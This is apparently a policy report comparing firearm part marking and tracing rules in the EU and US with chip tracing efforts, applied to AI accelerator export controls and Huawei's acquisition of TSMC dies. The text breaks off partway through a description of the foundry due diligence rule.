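Criminal law covers parts less fully than the marking rule does. The directive's definition of illicit manufacturing includes making an unmarked gun but not an unmarked barrel, though its definition of trafficking does include moving unmarked components between member countries. The European Commission's *Combating firearms trafficking and other firearms-related offences* (2026), a proposal for a new directive, would make it a crime to manufacture unmarked components, with a maximum sentence of at least eight years in prison. The maximum for falsifying or removing the mark on a gun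 or component would be at least four years.

A study for the Commission found that 14 member countries had not made tampering with marks a crime, although 25 of the 27 have ratified the Protocol, which requires this for marks on firearms. The proposal would also close the Protocol's gap on confiscated parts by requiring authorities that do not destroy a seized barrel to make sure it is marked and to record how they dispose of it.

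It is much harder to tell whether marks on parts have helped to solve crimes. The 2021 report credits the directive with better traceability, but it does not count traces that began with the number on a barrel or slide. Its most precise seizure figure is for whole weapons, the 15,949 alarm and signal guns of three brands that member countries seized between 2016 and 2020. It mentions a slow rise in seizures of 3D-printed guns and illegally made components but gives no numbers.

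The 2026 proposal identifies a "major data gap" on illegal firearms in general, which makes it hard to judge whether any policy works. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the evidence behind its proposals, rejected the first impact assessment in May 2025, partly because it did not convincingly show the scale of the problem. In November the board accepted a revised version with reservations, but found some data still missing.

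None of these Commission documents isolates the effect of marking parts. To do that, researchers would need to compare cases in which police found a loose component with its own number to cases in which the component had none. Without that comparison, the case for the rule rests mainly on reasoning like that in the pistol example. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how often police find a loose barrel or how often its number leads to a useful name.

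Better evidence may come from the Commission's five-yearly evaluation of the directive. In April 2026 the hunters' federation FACE wrote in *New Developments in European Firearms Policy* (2026) that the evaluation report was due late that year. In June officials met manufacturers, traders, hunters, sport shooters and collectors in Brussels. The European Commission's *Reality Check for the Evaluation of the Firearms Directive* (2026) reports that participants valued common rules but complained of obstacles where countries had gone beyond the directive.

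Future seizure statistics may not answer the question either. Under the 2025 regulation, the Commission will publish the quantities of goods that customs officers seize, including components. But for each seizure, officers must record the firearm's identifying details, such as its maker and serial number, and not those of its parts. The 2026 proposal would likewise introduce a standard set of data for seized firearms. Unless officials also record the numbers on loose parts, researchers will not be able to tell how often those numbers helped.

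## The American rule of one marked part, and guns built from kits

United States federal law requires a serial number on one part of a gun, the frame or receiver. When police find a loose pistol slide, it usually has no number to record. People can trade most parts other than the frame or receiver with no federal paperwork.

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires makers, importers and dealers to hold a licence, and it imposes duties to number guns, record sales and check buyers' backgrounds. *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court's main decision on how far the Act reaches, sets out the Act's definition of a firearm. One clause covers any weapon that fires a projectile with an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The next clause adds "the frame or receiver of any such weapon". A bare frame is therefore legally a gun, and a dealer who sells one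 has to check the buyer's background. A barrel is not legally a gun, and ATF accepts that it cannot regulate barrels, triggers, stocks or magazines sold on their own.

The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 used a broader definition, which counted "any part or parts" of a weapon as a firearm. When Congress replaced that law in 1968, a Senate committee explained that treating each small part as a weapon had proved impractical.

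The narrower rule saves a lot of work. The target shooter in the European example, who wore out a barrel and a slide, could replace both in most of the United States without anyone numbering the new parts or reporting the sale. The old barrel would be untraceable if a thief fitted it to another gun, but this matters little to investigators if police nearly always recover whole guns.

### Frames that are almost finished

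Because federal law regulates only one part of a gun, a person who can get that part without a serial number can buy the rest legally and assemble an untraceable gun. Federal law also lets people make guns for their own use without a licence or a serial number. Few people could do this in 1968, when most could not afford the milling equipment and materials.

Sellers later found a way to do most of the work for their customers. Polymer80 sold a pistol frame that a novice could finish in minutes by removing a few plastic tabs and drilling the remaining holes. It also sold a "Buy Build Shoot" kit with every component of a Glock-type pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube. Some sellers maintained that such products were not yet firearms, so they sold them without serial numbers, background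 checks or sales records.

The resulting gun is popularly known as a "ghost gun". ATF calls it a privately made firearm, a term that covers guns made from kits, from unfinished frames bought separately, or with a 3D printer.

### Receivers in two pieces

Gun design caused a different problem. ATF used to define the frame or receiver as the part that houses the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. No single part of an AR-15 rifle houses all of these. The lower receiver holds the hammer and trigger, and the upper receiver holds the bolt and takes the barrel. ATF had always treated the lower as the receiver, but some defendants argued that it did not fit the agency's definition, and several federal judges agreed. On that reading, an AR-15 had no regulated part until someone assembled it.

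Many newer pistols are modular in another way. In SIG Sauer's P320, the legal frame is a small metal chassis that holds the trigger mechanism and carries the serial number. The owner can lift it out and put it into a different grip with a different slide and barrel. The gun then looks different and may fire another calibre, but it is legally the same gun because it has the same chassis. Similarly, a server whose only recorded number belonged to one of its modules would still be recorded as the same server if every other part were replaced.

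### The 2022 rule

In 2022, ATF rewrote its definitions of frames and receivers to include parts that house only some of the key components. The rule names the AR-15's lower receiver as the regulated part. Where a frame splits into similar halves, such as a left and a right side, the maker must put the same serial number on both. A regulator would face a similar choice with a B200 GPU, whose two computing dies share one UUID.

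The rule also covers weapon parts kits that a buyer can readily complete, and partly finished frames and receivers that a buyer can readily make functional. To judge whether the work can be done readily, ATF considers the time, skill and equipment it takes, how easy it is, and whether the other parts are available. The rule exempts raw material, and a forging, casting or unmachined body does not count until it is clearly identifiable as an unfinished weapon part.

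Federal law still allows hobbyists to build guns at home without serial numbers. But a dealer who takes one into stock must mark it so that, in ATF's words, "recordkeeping and tracing is possible". Because the gun's records begin with the dealer, a later trace can find the person who bought it there, and the dealer's log shows who brought it in, but neither identifies the seller of the original kit.

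### When an unfinished object counts: *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Gun makers, home gunsmiths and others sued before ATF could enforce the rule. They argued that the 1968 Act does not cover kits or unfinished frames, however close to completion. A district court in Texas agreed and struck the rule down. The federal appeals court for Texas largely upheld that decision (Engelhardt, 2023). On 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by seven votes to two.

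Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion began with ordinary language. Words for man-made things, which linguists call artifact nouns, describe objects by their intended function, and people often use them before the object is finished. Someone who buys an IKEA table calls it a table while it is still in pieces. The "Buy Build Shoot" kit contains everything needed for a pistol and its purpose is obvious, so a speaker could also call it a weapon.

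Gorsuch compared the Polymer80 kit with a starter gun, which the Act expressly counts as a weapon. A starter gun normally fires blanks, but an unskilled person can convert it to fire bullets in less than an hour with an ordinary power tool. Congress must therefore have regarded that much work as ready conversion, and the kit takes no more.

The majority needed a further argument for unfinished frames, because the clause on frames does not mention conversion. Gorsuch cited another section of the Act, which requires makers to put the serial number on the "receiver or frame" of every firearm. The Act's definition of firearms includes silencers, which have no traditional frame, and weapons that are not yet complete. Gorsuch concluded that the phrase must cover some unfinished or unusual frames in that section, and he saw no reason to read it more narrowly elsewhere. ATF had also treated some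 unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and the challengers said they did not object to that practice.

The decision does not say how incomplete a kit must be before it no longer counts as a weapon. The Court did not need to settle this because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the government had to show only that it was valid for some products. Gorsuch compared the open question to the old puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap.

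Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that a kit without a working frame cannot be a weapon. He also argued that other laws, such as one requiring travellers to unload their firearms, make little sense if "firearm" includes a box of parts. Gorsuch replied that nobody can unload a silencer either, yet the Act plainly calls a silencer a firearm.

Thomas's argument from the wording was stronger. Congress wrote a conversion test into the clause on weapons and left it out of the clause on frames, which suggests that it meant only finished frames. Thomas also warned about a separate law that regulates the frames and receivers of machine guns. If a receiver includes anything that someone can readily turn into a receiver, an ordinary AR-15 receiver might count as a machine-gun receiver, and its owner might be a criminal. The government assured the Court that AR-15 receivers do not qualify, and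 the majority said its reading of the 1968 Act did not give ATF the power to treat them as machine-gun receivers.

The second dissenter, Justice Samuel Alito, questioned the lenient test that the majority applied to this kind of challenge and suggested asking the parties for further arguments on it. The majority answered that the challengers had accepted the test.

A legislature writing a chip law could avoid the dispute over wording by putting a conversion test into the definition of each regulated part. The test would have to differ from the starter gun standard, which is based on what one person can do in an hour with household tools. A bare computing die would not meet that standard, because joining the die to its memory takes an industrial packaging line, but a company with access to such a line could finish thousands of them. The chip test would have to be based on what a well-funded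 buyer can complete and how long that would take.

### The rule after the decision

ATF can still enforce the rule against most sellers, but the rule's future is uncertain. President Trump ordered a review of federal gun regulations in 2025. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated in May 2026, says that lawyers are still reviewing the more technically difficult rules, including this one, and that the agency will publish a proposal if it decides to change them. The Trump administration has defended the rule in court.

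On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, the Texas judge whose earlier ruling the Supreme Court had overturned, found the rule unlawful again on new grounds. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that he held that the rule is too vague and violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms, which in his view protects people who make their own guns. The Supreme Court had considered only whether ATF had exceeded its powers under the 1968 Act. O'Connor's order protects the manufacturer Defense Distributed and the members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally ...* (2026), the order applies only to some of the company's products, including an 80% complete frame for the M1911 pistol.

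Four days later another appeals court dismissed a complaint that the rule is too weak. ATF treats a partly finished AR-15 receiver as a firearm only if the seller includes the tools or jigs (guides for drilling and cutting) that make it easy to complete. California and Giffords, a gun control group, objected that a buyer can order the jig separately. A lower court had found ATF's position arbitrary in 2024. The appeals judges ruled unanimously that neither California nor Giffords had shown that the policy harmed them, and did not decide whether it was sound, according to *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge* (Stempel, 2026). A seller can therefore stay outside the rule by splitting one order into two. Chip sellers could do the same with GPU packages and the boards they fit if a law covered the two only when sold together.

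The records used to trace guns by serial number are also in dispute. The 2022 rule made dealers keep their sales records indefinitely. ATF now proposes a limit of either 20 or 30 years, and a similar limit for its own archive of closed dealers' records, according to *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, a law firm's summary. *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026) estimates that this could hinder about 50,000 traces a year. The figure may be high, since the article appeared on a website of Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. If it is roughly right, the proposal would affect about one in twelve trace requests, all for guns with usable serial numbers. Even a 20-year limit would satisfy the International Tracing Instrument.

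*United States v. Deare* (2026), which the Fifth Circuit decided in November, concerned a man convicted of conspiring to deal in guns without a licence. The court held that the Second Amendment covers gun sales and sent the case back to the trial court, but it did not decide whether licensing and record-keeping duties are constitutional. If courts eventually struck those duties down, makers could still number every frame, but investigators could not use the numbers to trace guns.

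### What the counts of ghost guns show

Police sent ATF about 1,600 suspected ghost guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Justice Department reports 27,490 for 2023 and 92,702 from 2017 through 2023, and it connects nearly 1,700 homicides to these guns. The government told the Supreme Court that efforts to trace the owners of such guns had been almost entirely futile.

A large gap therefore opened in the tracing system within a few years. But ATF receives more than 600,000 trace requests a year, and ghost guns made up less than 5% of them in 2023. That amounts to fewer traces than the 50,000 that Parsons expects the new limit on records to hinder.

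These figures are much weaker evidence of whether the 2022 rule worked. Reports rose nearly twelvefold between 2017 and 2021, or by about 85% a year. Over the next two years they rose by less than half, or about 20% a year. The rule took effect in August 2022, so it may have contributed to the slowdown, but there are other possible explanations. Growth from a very small base nearly always slows, and California and other states were passing their own laws against ghost guns in the same period. Kits sold before the rule also remained in people's homes, and police may recover the guns years after the sale, so even a complete halt to new sales would not have brought the 2023 figure down to zero.

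The counts also depend on what police choose to report. An officer who expects a trace to fail has little reason to request one, and some of the early growth may have come from departments starting to submit guns they would previously have kept in an evidence room. The guns are only "suspected" ghost guns because an officer can mistake a gun whose number was carefully removed for one that never had a number. A better test would compare states that already had strict laws in 2022 with states that relied on the federal rule alone, and would count guns by the date their kits were sold, but nobody records that date for unnumbered kits.

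### The International Tracing Instrument and modular weapons

The International Tracing Instrument also requires a mark on only one essential part, defined as one whose destruction would make the weapon permanently unusable. It only encourages states to mark other parts, including the barrel and the slide or cylinder. Diplomats wrote it in 2005, when the typical military rifle had one metal receiver that it kept for its whole service life.

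Modular rifles fit this scheme badly. An army can buy one model with several barrels and bolts and change its calibre in the field, so a record of the gun as it left the factory may not match the gun investigators find. If the upper and lower receivers carry different numbers, two officials looking at the same rifle may search for different numbers. All states could agree on a single control part for each design, as the United States has done with the AR-15's lower receiver. IANSA prefers marks on several parts, which is close to the European approach.

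Marks are easier to remove without a trace from plastic frames than from steel, and a person who 3D-prints a frame at home has no reason to number it. The Instrument asks states to mark or destroy any illicit weapon they find. As with the American duty on dealers, a weapon marked this way has a traceable history only from that point on.

Governments have discussed these designs for more than a decade. Some have wanted to add a supplement to the Instrument, while others have been reluctant to reopen a text that took long to negotiate. In 2024 they decided to set up a group of technical experts on new designs and production methods. Governments also discuss small arms at biennial UN meetings, most recently in June 2026. The Instrument is a political commitment, not a treaty, so recommendations from the group or the meetings do not legally oblige any factory to mark a second part.

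### Choosing the part that is hardest to make

The frame was a sensible part to mark in 1968 because almost everyone who wanted one had to get it from a factory, but it is a weaker choice now. In many modern pistols the barrel and slide contain most of the pressure of the shot, so a plastic frame is strong enough, and a cheap printer can make one. In one case, ATF describes 3D-printed frames, receivers and slides, and a finished plastic .22 pistol that its examiners found to work as a firearm. American law still requires the serial number on the frame, which amateurs have learned to make, rather than on the barrel, which is harder to make well.

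Marking more parts would close some of this gap, but amateurs can make regulated parts themselves. The designers of the FGC-9, a mostly 3D-printed gun released in 2020, intended it for countries that regulate barrels and bolts, and they published instructions for making both at home.

Marking a single part therefore works only as long as outsiders cannot easily make that part. The baseboard and chassis of an AI server would be poor choices because many electronics firms could build substitutes. The computing die is a much better choice because only a few companies can manufacture it, so a smuggler could not make an unnumbered one.

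## Marking and tracing ordinary microchips: weapons debris and military purchasing

Only a few companies can make advanced chips, but any trader can resell them, so tracing a chip depends on sales records held by firms that had no part in making it. Two long efforts with ordinary microchips have tested how good those records are. Since 2022, investigators have tried to trace chips found in Russian missiles and drones to the companies that bought them. The US military's purchasing agency began using plant DNA in 2012 to identify the suppliers of its chips.

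### The marks on an ordinary chip

Most ordinary chips have the maker's name or logo, a part number and a production code on the top surface. The part number identifies the model, which may exist in millions of copies. The production code gives the date or the lot, a batch made together. A common date code has two digits for the year and two for the week, so 2302 means the second week of 2023. Most major makers etch these marks with a laser and keep some of the codes secret, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Public Comments* (2012), a submission from the trade body for American chipmakers. Cheap chips rarely have a serial number.

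Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that also traces guns, sends teams to photograph weapons debris in Ukraine and record the marks on each part. Hayes (2025), in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, reports that the teams have documented well over 12,000 components since February 2022. That is a small share of the debris, since UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported about 100,000 foreign parts in the weapons used in strikes in October 2025 alone.

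Production codes are useful even before anyone contacts the maker. A Chinese company made a power converter between 9 and 15 January 2023, and investigators found it in an Iranian Shahed attack drone on 22 April, about 14 weeks later. In a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile from August 2024, investigators dated 466 components. Russian factories had made 29% of the components dated 2021 but 94% of those dated 2024, so the missile's builders had largely stopped using new foreign parts. Shahed-type drones still depend on foreign parts. Investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400 components from 20 of these drones, and all but 15 were foreign.

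Ukrainian documents described in *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* (Daly, 2026) indicate that Russia was still receiving foreign components within months of their manufacture in 2026. A date code is enough to show that sanctions have not cut off the supply, but identifying the seller requires tracing the part.

### How a trace proceeds, and where it ends

An investigator sends the maker the part number, production code and any other marks, and asks when it made the part, which distributor received it and who the intended user was. The maker searches its shipping records for the lot. If a distributor bought it, someone has to ask the distributor who the next buyer was, and so on down the chain. A gun trace follows the same steps with a serial number, but the law requires American gun dealers to answer. Conflict Armament Research is a private organisation, so chipmakers and distributors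 can ignore its requests.

A lot number can be enough to trace a component if the whole lot went to one buyer. In 2023 investigators found a Japanese component in a Shahed drone in Ukraine. UN experts had seen the same model in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. With the manufacturer's help, Conflict Armament Research established that the components came from one production batch, which went to a Hong Kong company in 2017. The stated end user was an electronics firm in China.

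Most traces are less complete. In 2024 investigators found components from a European company in the navigation systems of three North Korean missiles. The company had legally exported them to a Hong Kong distributor in several consignments. For the components in a missile recorded in March, the reported customers were three Chinese wholesalers. One of them had taken part in trade shows with North Korea since at least 2009, and another was also a customer for the components in the missiles recorded in September. These are good leads, but the trace ended at the wholesalers and did not follow the parts to a North Korean missile factory.

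Without serial numbers, every resale makes a trace less precise. Suppose a distributor buys a lot of 10,000 relays and sells 2,000 to each of five wholesalers. An investigator who finds one relay can identify the five wholesalers but cannot tell which of them bought it. The same problem arises when lots of ammunition are divided.

Conflict Armament Research sent more than 1,500 trace requests between February 2022 and April 2025. Hayes gives no total for the replies or for the traces that reached a named buyer. The best figures on replies are in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). It examined four American companies whose products made up more than 40% of nearly 2,500 analysed components from Russian weapons, according to Army Technology.

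| Company | Known requests | Replies | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments | Over 100 | No findings sent by July 2024 | None |
| Analog Devices | 20 | None by March 2024 | None |
| AMD | 23 | 23, within about four months | Date of manufacture and, where available, shipment date, distributor and intended user |
| Intel | Unknown | 31, after 1 to 14 months | Varied; one reply pointed to a public list of distributors |

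These companies sent 54 known replies and left more than 120 requests unanswered. The subcommittee did not count how many replies named a buyer, so its figures cannot be compared with the 75% of gun traces that ATF says produce a usable lead. Some requests went unanswered for reasons that had little to do with missing records. Texas Instruments began looking for the answers only after the subcommittee announced a hearing with a witness from Conflict Armament Research. Analog Devices said it contacted Conflict Armament Research in July 2024, after learning that the US government trusted the organisation.

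Even a willing maker may not know who bought its chips. Customers on Texas Instruments' website ticked a box confirming they were not military users, but did not have to name an end user. When US export officials asked about one suspicious customer, the company could give them only those confirmations. None of the four companies checked all its distributors' export controls every year, and Texas Instruments and Intel did not check them routinely.

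Conflict Armament Research has found that diversion typically happens after the maker's own sale, often at a distributor. According to Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components*, the chipmaker u-blox listed several ways its products could have reached Russian drones. Russia could have bought them before sanctions or smuggled them in, brokers could have resold surplus stock, or someone could have removed the chips from civilian products. If the chips came from a civilian product, even a perfect trace would end at that product's maker, which may have done nothing wrong. Makers have often replied that a part was not subject to export controls when they sold it.

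The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations rejected the argument that chips are too interchangeable to trace, pointing out that banks have to monitor money, which is even more interchangeable. The comparison is only partly fair, because a bank takes part in every transfer it monitors, while a chipmaker takes part only in the first sale. The subcommittee had a stronger case for asking chipmakers to demand better records from their distributors, since a chipmaker can refuse to supply a distributor that keeps none.

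Incomplete traces are also useful when investigators have many of them to compare. Conflict Armament Research compared hundreds of supply chains for parts from different makers, and many led to the same few large distributors. Investigators can see that a distributor keeps appearing even if they don't know which box each chip came from.

Some diversion can be found without a chip to examine. In early 2024 US export officials gave the four companies customs data to compare with their sales records, and each found customers that might be supplying Russia. AMD found 11 more with commercial screening software. Governments have also published a list of 50 product categories that Russia's arms industry wants, so that exporters check those orders more carefully. Hayes reports that the list covered more than 90% of the components in a sample from three types of weapon. These methods can help stop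 a supplier, but they cannot prove who diverted a particular chip.

### Plant DNA on military microchips

Investigators also have to ask whether the printed marks are genuine. Manufacturers confirmed that some of the components found in Ukraine were counterfeits of their products. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies spare parts to the armed forces, has the same problem when it buys chips. Military equipment often stays in use after its chips go out of production, and counterfeiters relabel old or damaged chips to meet the demand.

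The agency responded by requiring suppliers, from November 2012, to mark loose microcircuits with plant DNA, which is harder to copy than print. The DNA came from one company, Applied DNA Sciences. The supplier could mix it into its marking ink or apply it invisibly, and an inspector could later swab the chip and send the sample to a laboratory. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) explains that each supplier had its own DNA mark. All the chips from one supplier could therefore have the same DNA, like guns with a maker's stamp but no serial number. The rule did not apply to chips already mounted on circuit boards.

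The technology did well in the agency's tests. Manufacturers marked about 14,000 parts at an American plant and more than 350,000 at a factory abroad. A research organisation hired to defeat the mark could not do so, and the laboratory authenticated every swab from a trial.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the price. Some chips sell for a fraction of a cent, so even one extra cent would more than double their cost. Less than 1% of the semiconductor market went to the military, and manufacturers sold only about 1% of that directly to the government, so a maker would have had to change its production for less than 0.01% of the market. The agency offered to reimburse suppliers for the annual licence and expected to pay more for the chips, but that did not cover the cost of retesting a production line. Most major makers had also switched from ink to laser marking, and they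 did not want to depend on a single small company for the DNA.

Another objection was that the mark could identify only the last one or two sellers, because a chip might pass through many firms before a distributor added DNA. In *Point/Counterpoint* (Meraglia, 2014), a published exchange between the two sides, the association's Dustin Todd said the mark "only tells them where they bought it from last". Janice Meraglia of Applied DNA Sciences replied that a distributor's mark was meant to show where a chip had come from, and that only the original maker could certify it as authentic. Distributors had to hold full paperwork or test the chips before marking them.

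Meraglia's distinction is sound, but Todd's point about the chip's earlier history still holds. The same limitation applies to a home-made gun that gets its serial number from an American dealer.

The rule also changed who was willing to sell to the agency. Todd said the agency had bought 90% of its chips from makers and their authorised distributors before the rule, and more than 90% from other sources afterwards. *DNA marking of ICs still causing discontent* (McHale, 2015) quotes Dan Deisz of the chip supplier Rochester Electronics, who gave 80% for both figures and said the agency's costs had doubled in six quarters. Both men represented companies that opposed the rule. Meraglia answered that, as she understood it, the agency bought everything from suppliers it trusted. Both sides could be right, because the agency also trusted some distributors that the makers had not authorised. If the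 figures are even roughly correct, the anti-counterfeiting rule pushed the agency towards the sellers most likely to have counterfeit chips.

In December 2014 the agency announced that it had begun marking the chips itself at a test centre in Columbus, Ohio. It expected to mark about 85,000 a year, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2014), and said that relying on suppliers had added cost and delay. Swabbing a chip was supposed to reveal its supplier, lot number and contract. Before DNA marking, investigators had often struggled to identify the supplier once a chip was out of its packaging.

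Lee Mathiesen of Lansdale Semiconductor, a supplier of older chips, told McHale that the agency put the same DNA on everything, which would make tracing impossible. The two accounts conflict. Even if the chips shared a mark, staff could still have traced one by matching its printed lot number to a contract. Mathiesen also complained that unpacking genuine chips to mark them exposed them to damage.

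*DNA marking technology improves quality through fraud prevention* (Jones, 2016) reports that by September 2016 the laboratory had marked more than 120,000 chips, and more than 700,000 with DNA marks were in circulation. That November the agency began to require paperwork on a chip's history, or a test report, before a supplier could ship. The Defense Logistics Agency has kept the DNA mark, but its *Microcircuit Traceability & Counterfeit Mitigation* (2026) asked companies in April for new or alternative ways to trace individual microcircuits to their vendor after they leave their packaging.

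In 2012 the Semiconductor Industry Association recommended chips that generate their own identifier, which nobody could alter or transfer to another chip. AI accelerators already contain unique identifiers, but the association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes a US bill that would require new security mechanisms on such chips.

### What changes when the chip is an accelerator

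Several of these obstacles disappear for an accelerator. The maker does not have to add a number, and an investigator does not have to guess which part of a divided lot a module came from. An extra cent is prohibitive on a chip that costs half a cent, but ten dollars of record-keeping would be trivial for a module that costs tens of thousands. Household appliances such as dishwashers do not contain B200s, so an unexplained buyer is more suspicious. A factory that makes billions of cheap chips cannot easily record who received each one, but a single spreadsheet could list all 8,000 modules in the shipment described earlier.

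The industry's other objections still apply. In October 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) commented on a draft framework for tracing manufactured goods, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The association said the draft overlooked sales through distributors and companies that design chips but do not make them. NVIDIA is such a company, and it also sells through distributors. The association also warned that a customer may be a competitor, and that anyone who could search the records in bulk could work out a company's suppliers, customers and sales. This concern may be greater for accelerators, because a single large order can reveal a buyer's plans.

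The association's alternative was a voluntary system without a central store of sensitive data. Each company would keep its own records, and the system would hold only links to them and limit who could search and how often. American gun records are also spread among sellers, but gun dealers are legally required to answer trace requests. Texas Instruments went nearly two years without answering the first requests it received. A decentralised system for accelerators would need to legally require both makers and resellers to answer.

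Without that duty, a distributor could buy the 8,000 modules and sell them to three wholesalers without recording which serial numbers went to which wholesaler. A trace of one smuggled module would then end with three possible buyers, as it would for a relay that costs a few cents.

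## Dies and memory that reached Huawei before they were assembled

Parts can also be diverted before they are assembled into a module. Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend processors compete with NVIDIA's, obtained millions of foreign computing dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory and used them to make its own accelerators. A complete record of the modules NVIDIA sold would not have included these parts.

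### How US export rules divide the hardware

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gives each kind of controlled item a code. The codes for AI hardware appear in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS's rules also cover many chips made in foreign factories, because those factories depend on American technology, software and tools.

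| Code | Item | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | The most capable AI chips | Processing score of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | Less capable AI chips | Score from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | HBM on its own | More than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |
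| 4A090 | Computers that contain a controlled AI chip | Depends on the chip inside |

The processing score, officially "total processing performance", is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16, or 4,800. The density is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced dies in square millimetres, and it extends the controls to chips that are small but fast.

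HBM does no computing, so it has its own limit, a bandwidth density of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that transfers 400 gigabytes per second and covers 100 square millimetres has twice that density. BIS (2024) introduced this control on 2 December 2024 and gave exporters until 31 December to comply. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reports that, according to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. HBM's other uses do not exempt it, because the rule names HBM.

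The HBM control does not cover memory packaged with a processor if the package's "dominant function" is processing. Only the processor's performance then decides whether the package is a controlled AI chip. If the processor is weak enough, the package can normally go to China without a licence under these codes, even though the same memory would need one if shipped alone. To prevent a simple workaround, BIS still controls HBM that the exporter has only attached to a die that serves as its control interface.

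A licence exception lets some HBM go to China for packaging. BIS requires the designer of the final product to buy the memory directly, and the exporter to send it directly to the packaging site. The memory's density must also be below 3.3. These conditions are meant to keep middlemen out of the sale.

Officials consider memory, among other features, when they review finished chips. In January 2026 BIS (2026) agreed to review applications to sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a processing score below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, including that of the HBM in its package, below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

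The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company. It also restricts sales to data centers anywhere that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the data-center control leaves out HBM. HBM on its own needs a licence only for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, so a Korean factory can normally ship it to a packaging company in Taiwan without one.

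### Computing dies ordered through Sophgo

In 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that suppliers need a licence to sell to. A year later it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American technology. TSMC has said it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

In October 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) that Huawei had regained access to TSMC by exploiting its weak checks on end customers, and had obtained thousands of wafers. The orders came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-hardware maker Bitmain, and other Chinese design firms. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

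SemiAnalysis at first thought that the number of TSMC dies reaching Huawei was fairly small. In October 2024 it wrote that Huawei relied mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, for the dies in its Ascend 910B accelerator. Six months later, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), the firm wrote that TSMC had made the dies for the vast majority of 910Bs and of their successor, the 910C. It put the value of the wafers bought through Sophgo at about $500 million and the number of dies at 2.9 million.

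A 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two, so the 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C, the combination that SemiAnalysis gives. The price works out at about $170 a die.

Other estimates are of the same order. TrendForce reports that sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs. Industry sources also told the think tank that about 75% of 910Cs had completed advanced packaging. If that means a quarter fail in packaging, 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 working accelerators. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites an estimate of about 3 million dies from the analyst Lennart Heim.

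The evidence that TSMC made the dies is much better than the evidence for how many it made. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart several samples of the 910C and found TSMC dies and older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown can identify who made a die, but it can't show how many others are in a warehouse or which company ordered them.

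The stockpile gave Huawei time. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that the company shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, using dies from both TSMC and SMIC. In September 2025, they expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, by which time SMIC would be able to make enough of its own.

### How the foundry rule treats an unfinished chip

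A foundry manufactures other companies' designs and may not know how powerful the finished product will be. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and the file might not be enough to tell anyway. BIS previously told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a controlled chip.

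The January 2025 rule, usually known as the foundry due diligence rule, therefore reversed the burden of proof. It works in three steps.

1. A foundry or packaging company checks whether it is about to export an advanced logic chip. This means one made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a smaller one, or with transistors that are not flat.
2. If so, the company must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a AI chip for data centers, with all the licence requirements that follow.
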